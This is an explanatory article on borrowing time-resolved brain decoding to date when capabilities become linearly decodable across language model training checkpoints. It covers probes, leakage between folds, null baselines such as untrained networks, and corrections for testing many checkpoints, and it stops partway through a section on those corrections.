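# Dating when a capability appears across training checkpoints with time-resolved decoding

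## Brain decoding over time and the proposal to apply it to checkpoints

Neuroscientists use time-resolved decoding to find out when brain activity carries a particular piece of information. For example, they record signals from a person's head while the person looks at pictures. For each moment of the recording, they fit a separate simple classifier that guesses from the signals which kind of picture was on the screen. If the guesses become more accurate than chance about 80 milliseconds after a picture appears, the researchers conclude that the signals carry the information from about then on.

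A neural network also changes over time as it trains, and its developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at particular steps. The proposal is to run the neuroscientists' procedure on a series of checkpoints to date the appearance of a capability, such as telling nouns from verbs or tracking which object is in which box. Strictly, the procedure dates when information becomes decodable, meaning that a classifier can read it from the network's internal activity. It does not establish whether the model also expresses the information by using it in its output.

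Most research on language models describes only the finished model. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, points out that we learn little or nothing from this about how the model developed. The loss curve, the usual record of training, helps only a little. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an average over thousands of contexts can fall smoothly while one skill improves suddenly and another gradually. *Position* (2026), a call for a science of training dynamics, cites abrupt gains in particular skills that researchers saw only after they split the loss by type of example. To date such a gain, researchers need to measure one skill repeatedly through training and guard somewhat against mistaking noise for the start of the gain. Neuroscientists have had to develop roughly this kind of method for their own work.

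### An experiment with two kinds of picture

Suppose a volunteer wears a cap with 64 electrodes that measure small voltages on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same brain activity. The volunteer sees 40 pictures of faces and 40 of houses in random order, and each showing is a trial. The equipment takes a reading every 5 milliseconds, from 100 milliseconds before the picture appears until 600 milliseconds after, so each trial produces about 140 readings of 64 numbers each.

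Now take a single moment, say 100 milliseconds after the picture. There are 80 readings from that moment, one per trial. A linear classifier gives each electrode a weight, multiplies the voltages by the weights and adds everything up:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + b

The classifier outputs "face" if the sum is above zero and "house" otherwise. Fitting it means choosing the weights and the constant b that make its outputs correct as often as possible. With 64 weights and only 80 readings, some choice of weights will reproduce almost any labelling of the trials, even a random one, so a good score on the trials used for fitting is not evidence that the readings distinguish faces from houses.

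The remedy is cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the 80 trials into four blocks of 20, fits the classifier on three blocks, tests it on the fourth, and repeats until each block has been the test block once. Accuracy is the share of the 80 trials that the classifier labels correctly without having been trained on them. With two equally common kinds of picture, guessing gives 50% on average. The researcher then moves forward 5 milliseconds and repeats the procedure with new weights. About 140 rounds produce a curve of held-out accuracy against time.

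The part of the curve before the picture appears is the baseline. The brain has nothing to respond to yet, so accuracy should be around 50%, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the analysis. In *Decoding Dynamic Brain Patterns from Evoked Responses*, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2017) deliberately produced such an error by testing a classifier on the same trials they had fitted it on. Its accuracy was above chance even before the pictures appeared.

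Their tutorial also shows what a sound result looks like. Twenty volunteers viewed 48 objects, half animate (such as a parrot or a dog) and half inanimate (such as a chair or a banana), while 160 MEG sensors recorded their brain activity. Each object appeared 32 times, giving 1,536 trials per person. Accuracy in decoding animacy was at chance before the picture appeared, rose above chance about 80 milliseconds afterwards, and stayed there for almost all of the recording. Grootswagers and colleagues held out every trial of one object at a time, because a classifier trained on some trials of a car could recognise the car in other trials without having learned anything about animacy. At each time point, they tested whether accuracy across the twenty people exceeded 50%, so that the result would not depend on one unusual brain, and they corrected for the number of time points.

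The onset is the first time from which the effect is present and stays present. In this experiment it lies near 80 milliseconds.

### Checkpoints, items and probes

A language model starts with random weights. At each training step, it processes a batch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model would predict that text slightly better. One complete training is called a run. A number called the random seed determines a run's initial weights, the order of its data, or both. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Changing the seed in these runs changes both the initial weights and how documents are grouped into batches. Repeating a run is expensive, though, and their largest model with ten seeds has 410 million weights, which is small.

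To examine a checkpoint, a researcher runs test examples, or items, through the network. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, this list has 768 entries in each of 12 layers; in the 12-billion-parameter model, it has 5,120 entries in each of 36 layers. The researcher then trains a probe, which is a classifier, usually linear, to predict a label from these numbers, just as the classifier in the brain experiment predicts "face" or "house" from voltages. Training the probe does not change the network's weights.

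Pythia is the series that much of this work relies on. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public text in the same order, and published checkpoints on a fixed grid:

- step 0, the network at initialization, before any training (1 checkpoint)
- steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 (10 checkpoints)
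- every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000 (143 checkpoints)

That makes 154 checkpoints. Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. From step 1,000 on, neighbouring checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so an analysis of the public checkpoints can't date an event more precisely than that.

The early checkpoints at powers of two help to order capabilities that appear soon after training starts. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked 35 lexical categories in the output weights of Pythia-160M, and all the onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used checkpoints of another public model, OLMo-2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000 at intervals of 1,000, with about the same number of tokens per step as Pythia. If the same categories developed at the same pace in OLMo-2, they would all appear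 in the first interval, and we couldn't tell which came first.

### The proposed correspondence

The proposal matches the parts of the two procedures as follows.

| Brain recording | Network in training | Part in the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Trial (one showing of a picture) | Item (one test example given to a checkpoint) | The classifier learns from some and is scored on the rest |
| Participant | Run | The result should recur from one to the next |
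| Time sample | Checkpoint | Each gets its own classifier |
| Sensor | Hidden-state dimension | Each supplies one number to the classifier |
| Pre-stimulus baseline | Untrained network (step 0) | Accuracy before there is anything to find |

These pairings are hypotheses, and each row needs testing. The rows for trials and sensors look safe because a linear classifier works the same way on voltages and on hidden states. The other three are riskier. Many checkpoint studies have only one training run, which is like a brain experiment with one participant. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history and are usually tested on the same items. An untrained network has already received the item, unlike a brain before the picture appears, so its random weights may pass on enough of the input for a probe to succeed.

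In the row for time, the word means different things for brains and checkpoints. In the brain experiment, time is the few hundred milliseconds in which one brain responds to one picture. Something similar happens in a network during a single pass, as an item travels from the first layer to the last. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) distinguishes training time from inference time and warns that a finding about when information becomes available in one does not establish when it becomes available in the other. Checkpoints are saved over training time, so a closer parallel in neuroscience would be a study that showed the same child the same pictures every month for years.

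### The first studies that probed checkpoints

Researchers studied how networks change during training well before anyone borrowed methods from brain imaging to do so. Saphra and Lopez tracked an LSTM, an older type of language model, in 2018 and 2019. Work on large transformers, the design behind most current models, began a little later.

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained an ALBERT model, a transformer with 12 million parameters that learns to fill in masked words. Training it for a million steps took eight days and cost about 700 dollars. They fitted linear probes to the hidden states for two syntactic tasks (part of speech and type of phrase) and two semantic ones (which expressions refer to the same thing, and who did what to whom), and tested the probes on held-out text. The syntactic scores rose sharply in the first 100,000 steps and then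 levelled off. The score for who did what to whom peaked at around 150,000 steps and then fell slightly. Because all four curves had similar shapes, they concluded that syntax and semantics develop together.

They did find an order among kinds of word. When they tested how well the model's final representations preserved the identity of its input tokens, function words such as determiners and prepositions came first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns. Facts were less orderly. They print the model's answer to what Hamburg airport is named after at four checkpoints, and it is right at step 200,000 but wrong at 100,000, 500,000 and one million. Dating onset by the first correct answer would count a fact that the model later lost, so the definition of onset requires an effect to stay present.

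A year later Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa, a similar model with 125 million parameters, and examined about 62 checkpoints. Only one of their five test packages fitted probes to hidden states. The others tested the model's own predictions, for instance whether it scored a grammatical sentence higher than a matching ungrammatical one. In the package with fitted probes, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training. Most measures of factual and commonsense knowledge took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best score, and many reasoning tasks showed little or no improvement. The order was the same when they trained further models on other kinds and amounts of text.

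The ALBERT study reports that factual knowledge does not generally improve as training goes on, while the RoBERTa study reports that it does. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of test questions. The ALBERT study used a subset of one collection, and RoBERTa's scores on that collection also level off early. This explanation seems plausible, and it shows that the date assigned to a capability depends on the questions used to measure it.

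Both studies used the core of the brain-imaging procedure, fitting a new linear probe at each checkpoint and scoring it on text the probe had not seen. Liu and colleagues also included baselines such as random guessing and a probe on random vectors. Neither study tested statistically whether accuracy at a given checkpoint exceeded chance, so neither needed to correct for the number of checkpoints. Neither repeated a run with a new seed to see whether the dates would change.

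Liu and colleagues dated each kind of knowledge by the step at which the score reached 90, 95 or 97% of its maximum. This is a reasonable way to compare speeds of learning, but it gives a date even when the model has learned little or nothing. If guessing gives 50% on a two-way task and the model's best score is 55%, then 90% of that maximum is 49.5%, which the untrained network will probably reach by luck. On one of their own reasoning tasks, the model scored highest at initialization, so this method would date the knowledge to before any training.

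Separate papers have since supplied the missing parts. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* compares its probes with an untrained network and with 1,000 reshufflings of the data. *Learning to Read Out* counts an onset only if accuracy stays above a threshold for three checkpoints in a row. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probes every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B but cannot date the onset, because decoding already beats its baseline at the first checkpoint. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) draws on neuroscience in a different way, comparing probing and benchmark scores across checkpoints with a brain-encoding score, which measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity.

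### False positives and wrong dates

A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect where there is none. Luck alone can produce one. Someone who labels the 80 pictures by flipping a coin will get 45 or more right about one time in six. To judge an accuracy, a researcher therefore needs its null distribution, which is how the accuracy varies when there is nothing to decode. Researchers usually call a result significant if one at least as high would occur less than 5% of the time under that distribution. That risk is tolerable at a single checkpoint, but testing 154 checkpoints of a network that never acquires the capability yields between seven and eight false positives on average. A researcher who takes the first significant checkpoint as the onset may be picking one of these false positives, so the dates will tend to be too early unless the analysis corrects for the number of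 tests. With weak data, the dates can instead be too late, because a real effect can go undetected for many checkpoints.

Either error can do harm if a developer acts on the date. A developer might use a small run to forecast when a larger one will acquire a dangerous skill, and schedule an expensive safety test accordingly. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gives some support for such forecasts, since it found that Pythia models of different sizes tend to develop the abilities it tested after about the same number of tokens. If the forecast rests on a false positive, the developer tests too early, finds nothing, and may be reassured about a model that has yet to learn the skill. If the date is too late, the model has the skill for a while before anyone tests for it.

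Researchers can also use the date of a change to decide which training text to search for its cause. Biderman and colleagues provide a tool that reconstructs exactly which text a Pythia model processed at each step. They also report that after step 65,000, the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were frequent in the training data, a pattern absent from earlier checkpoints. A researcher looking for the cause would naturally start with the text around that step. But the interval between two checkpoints holds 1,024,000 sequences, and that much varied English text will contain something that looks like an explanation for almost anything. A researcher with the wrong date would therefore search the wrong text and may well still find an explanation that seems convincing.

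Checking such an explanation requires changing the data and training again. Biderman and colleagues did this for gender bias. They retrained models with most pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of training switched to feminine forms, and bias fell on the benchmark they were targeting. Even the shorter stretch is about 10,000 training steps, which is a lot of computation to waste if the date was noise.

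## Decoding at a single checkpoint and choosing what counts as chance

Before dating a capability across many checkpoints, a researcher has to measure accuracy properly at one checkpoint and decide what to compare it with. In an example from English grammar, the model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and should continue with "are" rather than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. *Learning to Read Out* includes 320 prompts of this kind, which combine 20 nouns, each in the singular and the plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet" and "near the wall". The probe has to predict from the hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural. Half of the subjects are singular and half are plural, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

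### Fitting and scoring the probe

The researcher first runs all 320 prompts through the checkpoint and saves a hidden state for each from a chosen layer and token position. In a model like Pythia, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the state at the last token can reflect the whole prompt. The grammar probe uses that last-token state from the end of the network, just before the model turns it into a prediction. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* averages the states of all tokens in each layer, which is simple but blurs word order.

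Next, the researcher divides the prompts into folds, the blocks that take turns as the test set. With five folds and all the prompts for a noun in the same fold, each probe trains on 16 nouns (256 prompts) and faces the other four nouns (64 prompts) as a test. The researcher rescales every hidden-state dimension to mean zero and standard deviation one, computing both from the training prompts alone, and fits a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it gives the probability that the subject is plural as

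p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds one weight per dimension and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimize

½‖w‖² − C × (sum over training prompts of the log probability of the correct label)

The first term is a regularization penalty on large weights, and a smaller C strengthens it. The grammar probe uses C = 1. A Pythia-6.9B hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and there are only 256 training prompts, so many choices of w fit the training labels perfectly. The penalty favours small weights, which usually do better on new prompts.

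A regularized classifier still needs to be tested on held-out items. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) fitted a regularized linear classifier to 48 prompts, half of them on politically sensitive topics, and scored it on the same prompts. The paper acknowledges that the result shows only that these 48 prompts are separable.

### Items that leak between folds

If the researcher had assigned the 320 prompts to folds at random, "The keys to the cabinet" might be in the training set and "The keys near the wall" in the test set. The probe could then succeed just by recognising "keys", much as the animacy decoder could by recognising a familiar car. The phrase "to the cabinet" would also appear in both sets, but it is harmless because it occurs equally often with singular and plural subjects. A repeated element leaks only if it predicts the label, as names, templates and source documents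 can. For example, if one template produces mostly "true" statements, all of its prompts belong in one fold.

*Learning to Read Out* measured such a leak in its other experiment, where probes read a word's lexical category from the model's output weights. "Dog" and "dog" are separate tokens with separate weights but belong to the same category. Under a random split, 37% of the test tokens in the category being decoded had a variant in the training set. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median final accuracy in Pythia-160M from 0.874 to 0.841. One category, with 24 tokens from only 14 words, then scored 0.500 at every checkpoint, so all of its apparent decodability had come from the leak. The leak had less effect on the onset dates, since the median difference in accuracy between the two splits was at most 0.005 at steps 256 and 512, and the median onset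 stayed at step 256.

On other tasks, a probe may score above chance even on an untrained network, because the network still gives each word its own hidden state and the probe can recognise words from its training data. This seems to happen with the paper's number prompts ("Which is greater, 64 or 84?"). Both orders of a pair are in the same fold, but 84 also appears in other pairs, so a probe can learn roughly how large each number is. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, the probes already score 0.86 to 0.89 on these prompts.

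### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

A network with 12 layers yields 12 accuracies, and reporting only the highest biases the result upward, because each accuracy is partly luck and the highest tends to be the luckiest. If there were nothing to decode and the layers' errors were independent, the best of 12 accuracies on 200 items would average nearly 56%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix describe the same bias for classifier settings, where reporting only the smallest of several estimated error rates makes a method look better than it is.

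The simplest remedy is to fix the layer before looking at any scores. Another is nested cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the training folds again, picks the best layer on those inner splits, and scores only that layer on the untouched fold. The same procedure sets C for the lexical-category probes, from the values 0.1, 1 and 10. The layer or the selection rule also has to stay the same across checkpoints. Otherwise a jump in accuracy may only mean that the researcher switched layers.

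### Sampling error

A probe that guesses on 200 items gets 100 right on average, but it may well get 93 or 108 in a particular test. If the items are independent and the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a chance accuracy of p = 0.5 and n = 200 test items, the standard error is 0.035. Guessing exceeds 0.5 by more than 1.645 standard errors about 5% of the time, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an accuracy of about 0.558. With 2,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.011 and the required accuracy to about 0.518.

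The exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of at least z correct guesses between two equally likely labels:

P(z) = Σ (n choose i) × (1/2)ⁿ, summed over i from z to n

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, tabulated the accuracy that a two-way decoder must exceed to beat chance at the 5% level: 70% with 20 items, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100, 56% with 200 and 53.6% with 500. They also ran classifiers on 100 sets of pure noise and found accuracies as high as 70% in small samples. Only more data helped much; changing the classifier or the number of folds, or repeating the cross-validation, made little difference.

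Small item sets can also make an onset appear later than it is. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 0.55, a test with 200 items will miss it about two times in three, while a test with 2,000 items will almost always detect it.

All these numbers are correct only if the items are independent, and prompts built from templates are not. The eight prompts that begin "The keys" are so alike that a probe may label all of them correctly or all of them wrongly. If this happened for all 40 noun forms, the 320 grammar prompts would count as only 40 independent items, and the standard error would be 0.079 instead of 0.028.

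*Learning to Read Out* reports an accuracy of 0.60 on these prompts for an untrained Pythia-6.9B. That is 3.6 standard errors above chance if the prompts are independent, but only 1.3 if they carry as much information as 40 independent prompts. On a related set of 2,000 prompts built from 30 nouns, the untrained network scores 0.43, which the paper doesn't explain. Luck would almost never produce a score that far below 50% if the 2,000 prompts were independent, but it easily could if the independent units are the 60 noun forms, because the score is then only about one standard error below chance.

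### Why cross-validation breaks the binomial formula

Cross-validation adds another kind of dependence. With five folds, any two of the five probes share three quarters of their training data, so they tend to make similar mistakes. Each item also helps to train the probes that are scored on other items. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that the variance of a cross-validated score has three parts:

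Var = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ

In this formula, n is the number of items, m is the number in each fold, and σ² is the variance of the error on a single item. ω is the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. The binomial formula sets both covariances to zero. Even a tiny γ can matter because it applies to so many pairs of items. With 200 items in five folds, σ² = 0.25 and ω = 0, a γ of 0.001 raises the standard error from 0.035 to 0.045.

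No formula can estimate ω and γ from the errors and correct for them without bias for all kinds of data. Averages of products of errors have expected values σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the mean error. Recovering the variance requires weighting these by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1, but the unknown μ² cancels only if the weights add up to 0. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits does not solve the problem, because it produces no new items.

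In *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) generated 10,000 datasets of random noise for each of several designs, with 30 to 100 trials per dataset, and counted how often a test at the 5% level falsely found an effect.

| Cross-validation scheme | Binomial test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one trial out | 8–10% | 4% |
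| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| 2 folds, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

The error can go in either direction, and it also depends on the number of features. With another classifier and leave-one-out cross-validation, the binomial test indicated an effect in 13% of random datasets with 40 features but only 2% of those with 10,000. The choice of test also mattered in real data from 16 patients with severe brain damage who were asked to answer questions through an EEG device. Three passed the binomial test for following instructions, but only one of those three passed the permutation test.

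A permutation test builds the null distribution from the data. The researcher shuffles the labels and reruns the entire cross-validation, perhaps 999 times. If k of the B shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). The shuffled scores come from the same folds and overlapping training sets as the real score, so the test accounts for both. Combrisson and Jerbi found that binomial and permutation thresholds were close on their own noise data, and they suggest checking the quicker binomial formula against permutations on part of the data.

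The shuffling has to preserve the groups of items. It is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if the hidden states carried no information about the labels, reshuffling the labels would not change the joint distribution of the data. Shuffling the 320 grammar labels one by one would give "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys near the wall" different labels, which never happens in the real data, and would make the null distribution too narrow. It is better to decide for each noun whether to swap "singular" and "plural" in all 16 of its prompts. Twenty nouns allow about a million arrangements, which is enough.

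Neuroscientists reuse every trial because brain recordings are expensive, but language model researchers can often test on new prompts, which are easy to produce. If the researcher fits the probe once and scores it on a separate set of independent items, the binomial test is valid, as Noirhomme and colleagues note. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) follows this design. It fixes the layer in advance, trains on 450 prompts and tests on 2,474 others. To measure uncertainty, it resamples the test prompts with replacement 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the grammar task, the new items would need new nouns, and the researcher would resample whole nouns rather than single prompts.

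### Five baselines and what each can show

So far, chance has meant 50%, or whatever score shuffled labels produce. There are other candidates, and they support different conclusions.

| Null | What the researcher changes | What a score above it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels at random | The hidden states carry some information about the label |
| Random features | Replaces the hidden states with random numbers | The score is not just a product of fitting many weights |
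| Surface features | Replaces the hidden states with word counts | The label is easier to read from the hidden states than from the words |
| Untrained network (step 0) | Goes back to the start of the same run | The label has become easier to read during training |
| Re-initialized networks | Draws fresh random weights many times | An untrained network of this design would rarely score so high |

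Shuffled labels normally bring accuracy back to about 50%. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 hidden states from each of three models that process images and text, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. Other probes on the same hidden states, with real labels, reached 0.99. The near-chance result suggests that the cross-validation is sound, but one random labelling per model gives only one draw from the null distribution, and a p-value needs many.

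To control for surface features, researchers fit the same kind of classifier to the text alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* represents each text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and in one of its four tasks requires the hidden-state probe to do at least 10 percentage points better. This guards against a probe that relies only on telltale words. But the text is the same at every checkpoint, so the text-only score stays constant across training. It also does not measure how much of the text a probe can recover from an untrained network.

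A linear probe can decode a lot from an untrained network. The network assigns each token a random vector, but the same token always gets the same vector. The random layers mix and distort these vectors without destroying them, and random vectors in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The probe can therefore often detect which words a prompt contained, and if those words predict the label, it can predict the label. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for meaningful features in small sets of hidden-state dimensions, found average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 in three untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 in their trained versions, where 0.5 is chance. It attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that survive the random layers.

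Comparing a probe with probes trained on shuffled labels cannot show whether its accuracy is due to the model's training. Consider the prompt "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the probe has to say whether the recipient is the first or the second name. On 2,000 such prompts, *Learning to Read Out* reports an accuracy of 0.928 for an untrained Pythia-6.9B, while probes on shuffled labels stay below 0.56. The shuffled-label test is therefore significant at step 0, and a researcher who relied on it would date the onset to before any training. The test correctly detects information about the label in the hidden states, but that information comes from the prompt rather than from learning. Adding more items increases the risk of this mistake, because even a step-0 accuracy of 0.52 becomes significant if the test set is large enough.

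### Probing networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) examines this problem in detail. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately skipped the correction for testing many places at once.

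The paper's counterpart to the salmon is BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. They tested many summary dimensions in every layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive or negative. Some passed the 5% test without correction, but the researchers expect these weak correlations to vanish after correcting for the number of tests. However, a probe on the same random network also achieved above-chance cross-validated accuracy, which is harder to dismiss as luck.

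For such cases, the paper proposes replacing the usual null with many random networks. The researcher draws new random weights B times, repeats the whole analysis on each network, and computes the p-value as in the permutation test, using the B scores from random networks in place of the shuffled ones. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and the trained network passes at the 5% level if at most four random networks match or beat its score.

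The paper applies the test to three tasks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on 1,000 film-review sentences beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT. None of the layers differed significantly from the 100 re-initialized networks, although the later layers were moving ahead of them.
- **Parts of speech.** On 500 sentences, the middle layers of BERT beat the re-initialized networks and the other layers did not. Even in the middle layers, the advantage was much smaller than the advantage over always guessing the most common label.
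- **Place names.** Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the researchers kept the trained input vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The input vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained final layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

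The comparison measures how much information training added, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learns nothing about sentiment. The probe received an average over all the tokens of a sentence, and words like "terrible" reveal a good deal before any processing, which leaves training little to add in this setup. The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech. The layers that fail the test do contain the information, but much of it was already available from the tokens.

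The place-name experiment also shows that "untrained" needs a precise definition. Its random networks had trained input vectors, so the experiment measured what the trained layers add to those vectors. A baseline for dating learning from the start of a run needs random input vectors too, because trained ones would include geography the model learned during training.

### Comparing each checkpoint with untrained networks

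A simple correction is to require a fixed gain over step 0. *Learning to Read Out* does this for its lexical categories, which count as decodable only when accuracy is at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its value at initialization. This corrects for what can already be decoded from the untrained network, but the margin is the same however many items are tested. If two networks both guess independently on 200 items, a given one will beat the other by 0.05 or more about one time in six. The requirement that the gain last for three checkpoints helps, but only to the extent that errors differ between checkpoints.

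A better correction compares the networks item by item. The researcher gives the same items to the checkpoint and to several untrained networks of the same design, and fits every probe with the same layer, token position, folds and penalty. For item i, let aᵢ be 1 if the checkpoint's probe is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let uᵢ be the share of untrained networks whose probes are right. The gain from training is the average difference:

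D = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − uᵢ)

Pairing helps because some items are easy for every network and others are hard for every network, and neither kind provides evidence about learning. Suppose there are 200 independent test items, an untrained network gets 120 right (0.60), and a checkpoint gets 134 right (0.67). Both scores are significantly above 50%. If we treat them as separate samples, the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.048 and is not significant. But suppose both networks are right on 107 items and both are wrong on 53. Of the remaining 40 items, the checkpoint alone is right on 27 and the untrained network alone on 13. If training had made no difference, each network would be equally likely to be the one that is right on each of these 40 items, and the checkpoint would be right on 27 or more only about 2% of the time.

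This calculation accounts for luck in the choice of items, but a single untrained network may be unusually good or bad. Ranking the checkpoint's accuracy among those of many re-initialized networks, as *Dead Salmons* does, accounts for luck in the random weights. Neither check requires training another language model. The new networks should draw their weights from the same distribution as the original run, since the scale of the weights affects how much information about the input the network preserves. A researcher who wants to test many checkpoints will need more than 100 new networks, because the stricter significance threshold requires smaller p-values than 100 networks can give.

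Pairing doesn't remove the other difficulties. If several items share a noun, the researcher should average the differences within each noun and treat nouns as the units. Bengio and Grandvalet also prove their result for paired comparisons, so the coin-tossing calculation is still only approximate under cross-validation, though a separate test set avoids this problem.

The comparison also can't show much improvement when the untrained network already scores high. On the prompts about Lisa and Jane, that network leaves only 7% of the items for training to improve. A researcher who can choose the items should look for a task on which untrained networks and text-only classifiers both score near 50%. The grammar prompts come close, because the probe is tested on nouns that were not in its training data. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on them rises from 0.60 at step 0 to 0.93 at step 512. That is a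 gain of about four standard errors, even if we count the 320 prompts as only 40 independent ones and ignore the pairing.

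## Correcting for tests at many checkpoints

Suppose a researcher probes all 154 public Pythia checkpoints for a capability that the model never acquires, and tests each accuracy at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴ = 0.9996

This probability is the family-wise error rate, where the family is all the tests the researcher looks through. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 154 tests, the threshold per test is 0.05/154 = 0.000325. With 200 independent items, this raises the accuracy needed for significance from about 0.56 to about 0.62.

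Probing more layers and tasks multiplies the number of tests. Probing 12 layers at every checkpoint requires 1,848 tests, and doing so for four tasks requires 7,392. With 7,392 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0000068 and the required accuracy is about 0.65. Fixing the layer in advance reduces the number of tests by a factor of 12.

Researchers have to decide which tests to correct together as a family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses training with random rewards to study what language models can do, sorts 290 tests into seven families. One family holds 12 comparisons between stages of development, and another holds 32 comparisons of checkpoints and protocols in additional models. The paper corrects within each family and again across all 290 tests, and it notes that neither correction covers earlier choices of protocol and hypothesis. When researchers date an onset,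 the family should include at least the tests at every checkpoint they might have named as the onset.

Some researchers instead require several significant results in a row. Groppe, Urbach and Kutas (2011), in *Mass univariate analysis of event-related brain potentials/fields I*, cite a brain study that required 15, and object that the overall error rate of such a rule is hard to know. In a series of 154 independent tests with no real effect, three significant results in a row occur about 2% of the time. But if a false positive at one checkpoint recurs at the next with probability 0.7, because both checkpoints are tested on the same items, about two-thirds of such series contain a run of three.

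### Corrections that need only p-values

An invented series of ten checkpoints is enough to compare the methods. In this series, the capability appears at checkpoint 5, and the high value at checkpoint 2 is luck. For each checkpoint, z is the number of standard errors by which accuracy exceeds chance, and p is the one-sided p-value.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
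| z | 0.3 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| p | 0.382 | 0.018 | 0.655 | 0.212 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.0062 | 0.0019 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |

Without correction, checkpoint 2 and checkpoints 5 to 10 are significant. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005, and only checkpoints 8, 9 and 10 pass. It is valid under any dependence between the tests, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. When tests are correlated, that sum can be much higher than the actual probability, which makes the correction stricter than necessary.

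Holm's version gains some power while keeping the same limit on the chance of any false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first failure. In the series, 0.0062 is below 0.05/7 = 0.0071, so checkpoint 7 passes too. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this correction to judge which of its probes beat their null distributions.

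Benjamini and Hochberg's method (BH) has a different aim. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the tests declared significant. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

where q is the tolerated share, here 0.05. All tests up to the k-th are significant. The sixth-smallest p-value in the series, 0.018, is below 6 × 0.005 = 0.030, while the seventh, 0.045, is above 0.035. The method therefore accepts six checkpoints, namely 6 to 10 and the lucky checkpoint 2.

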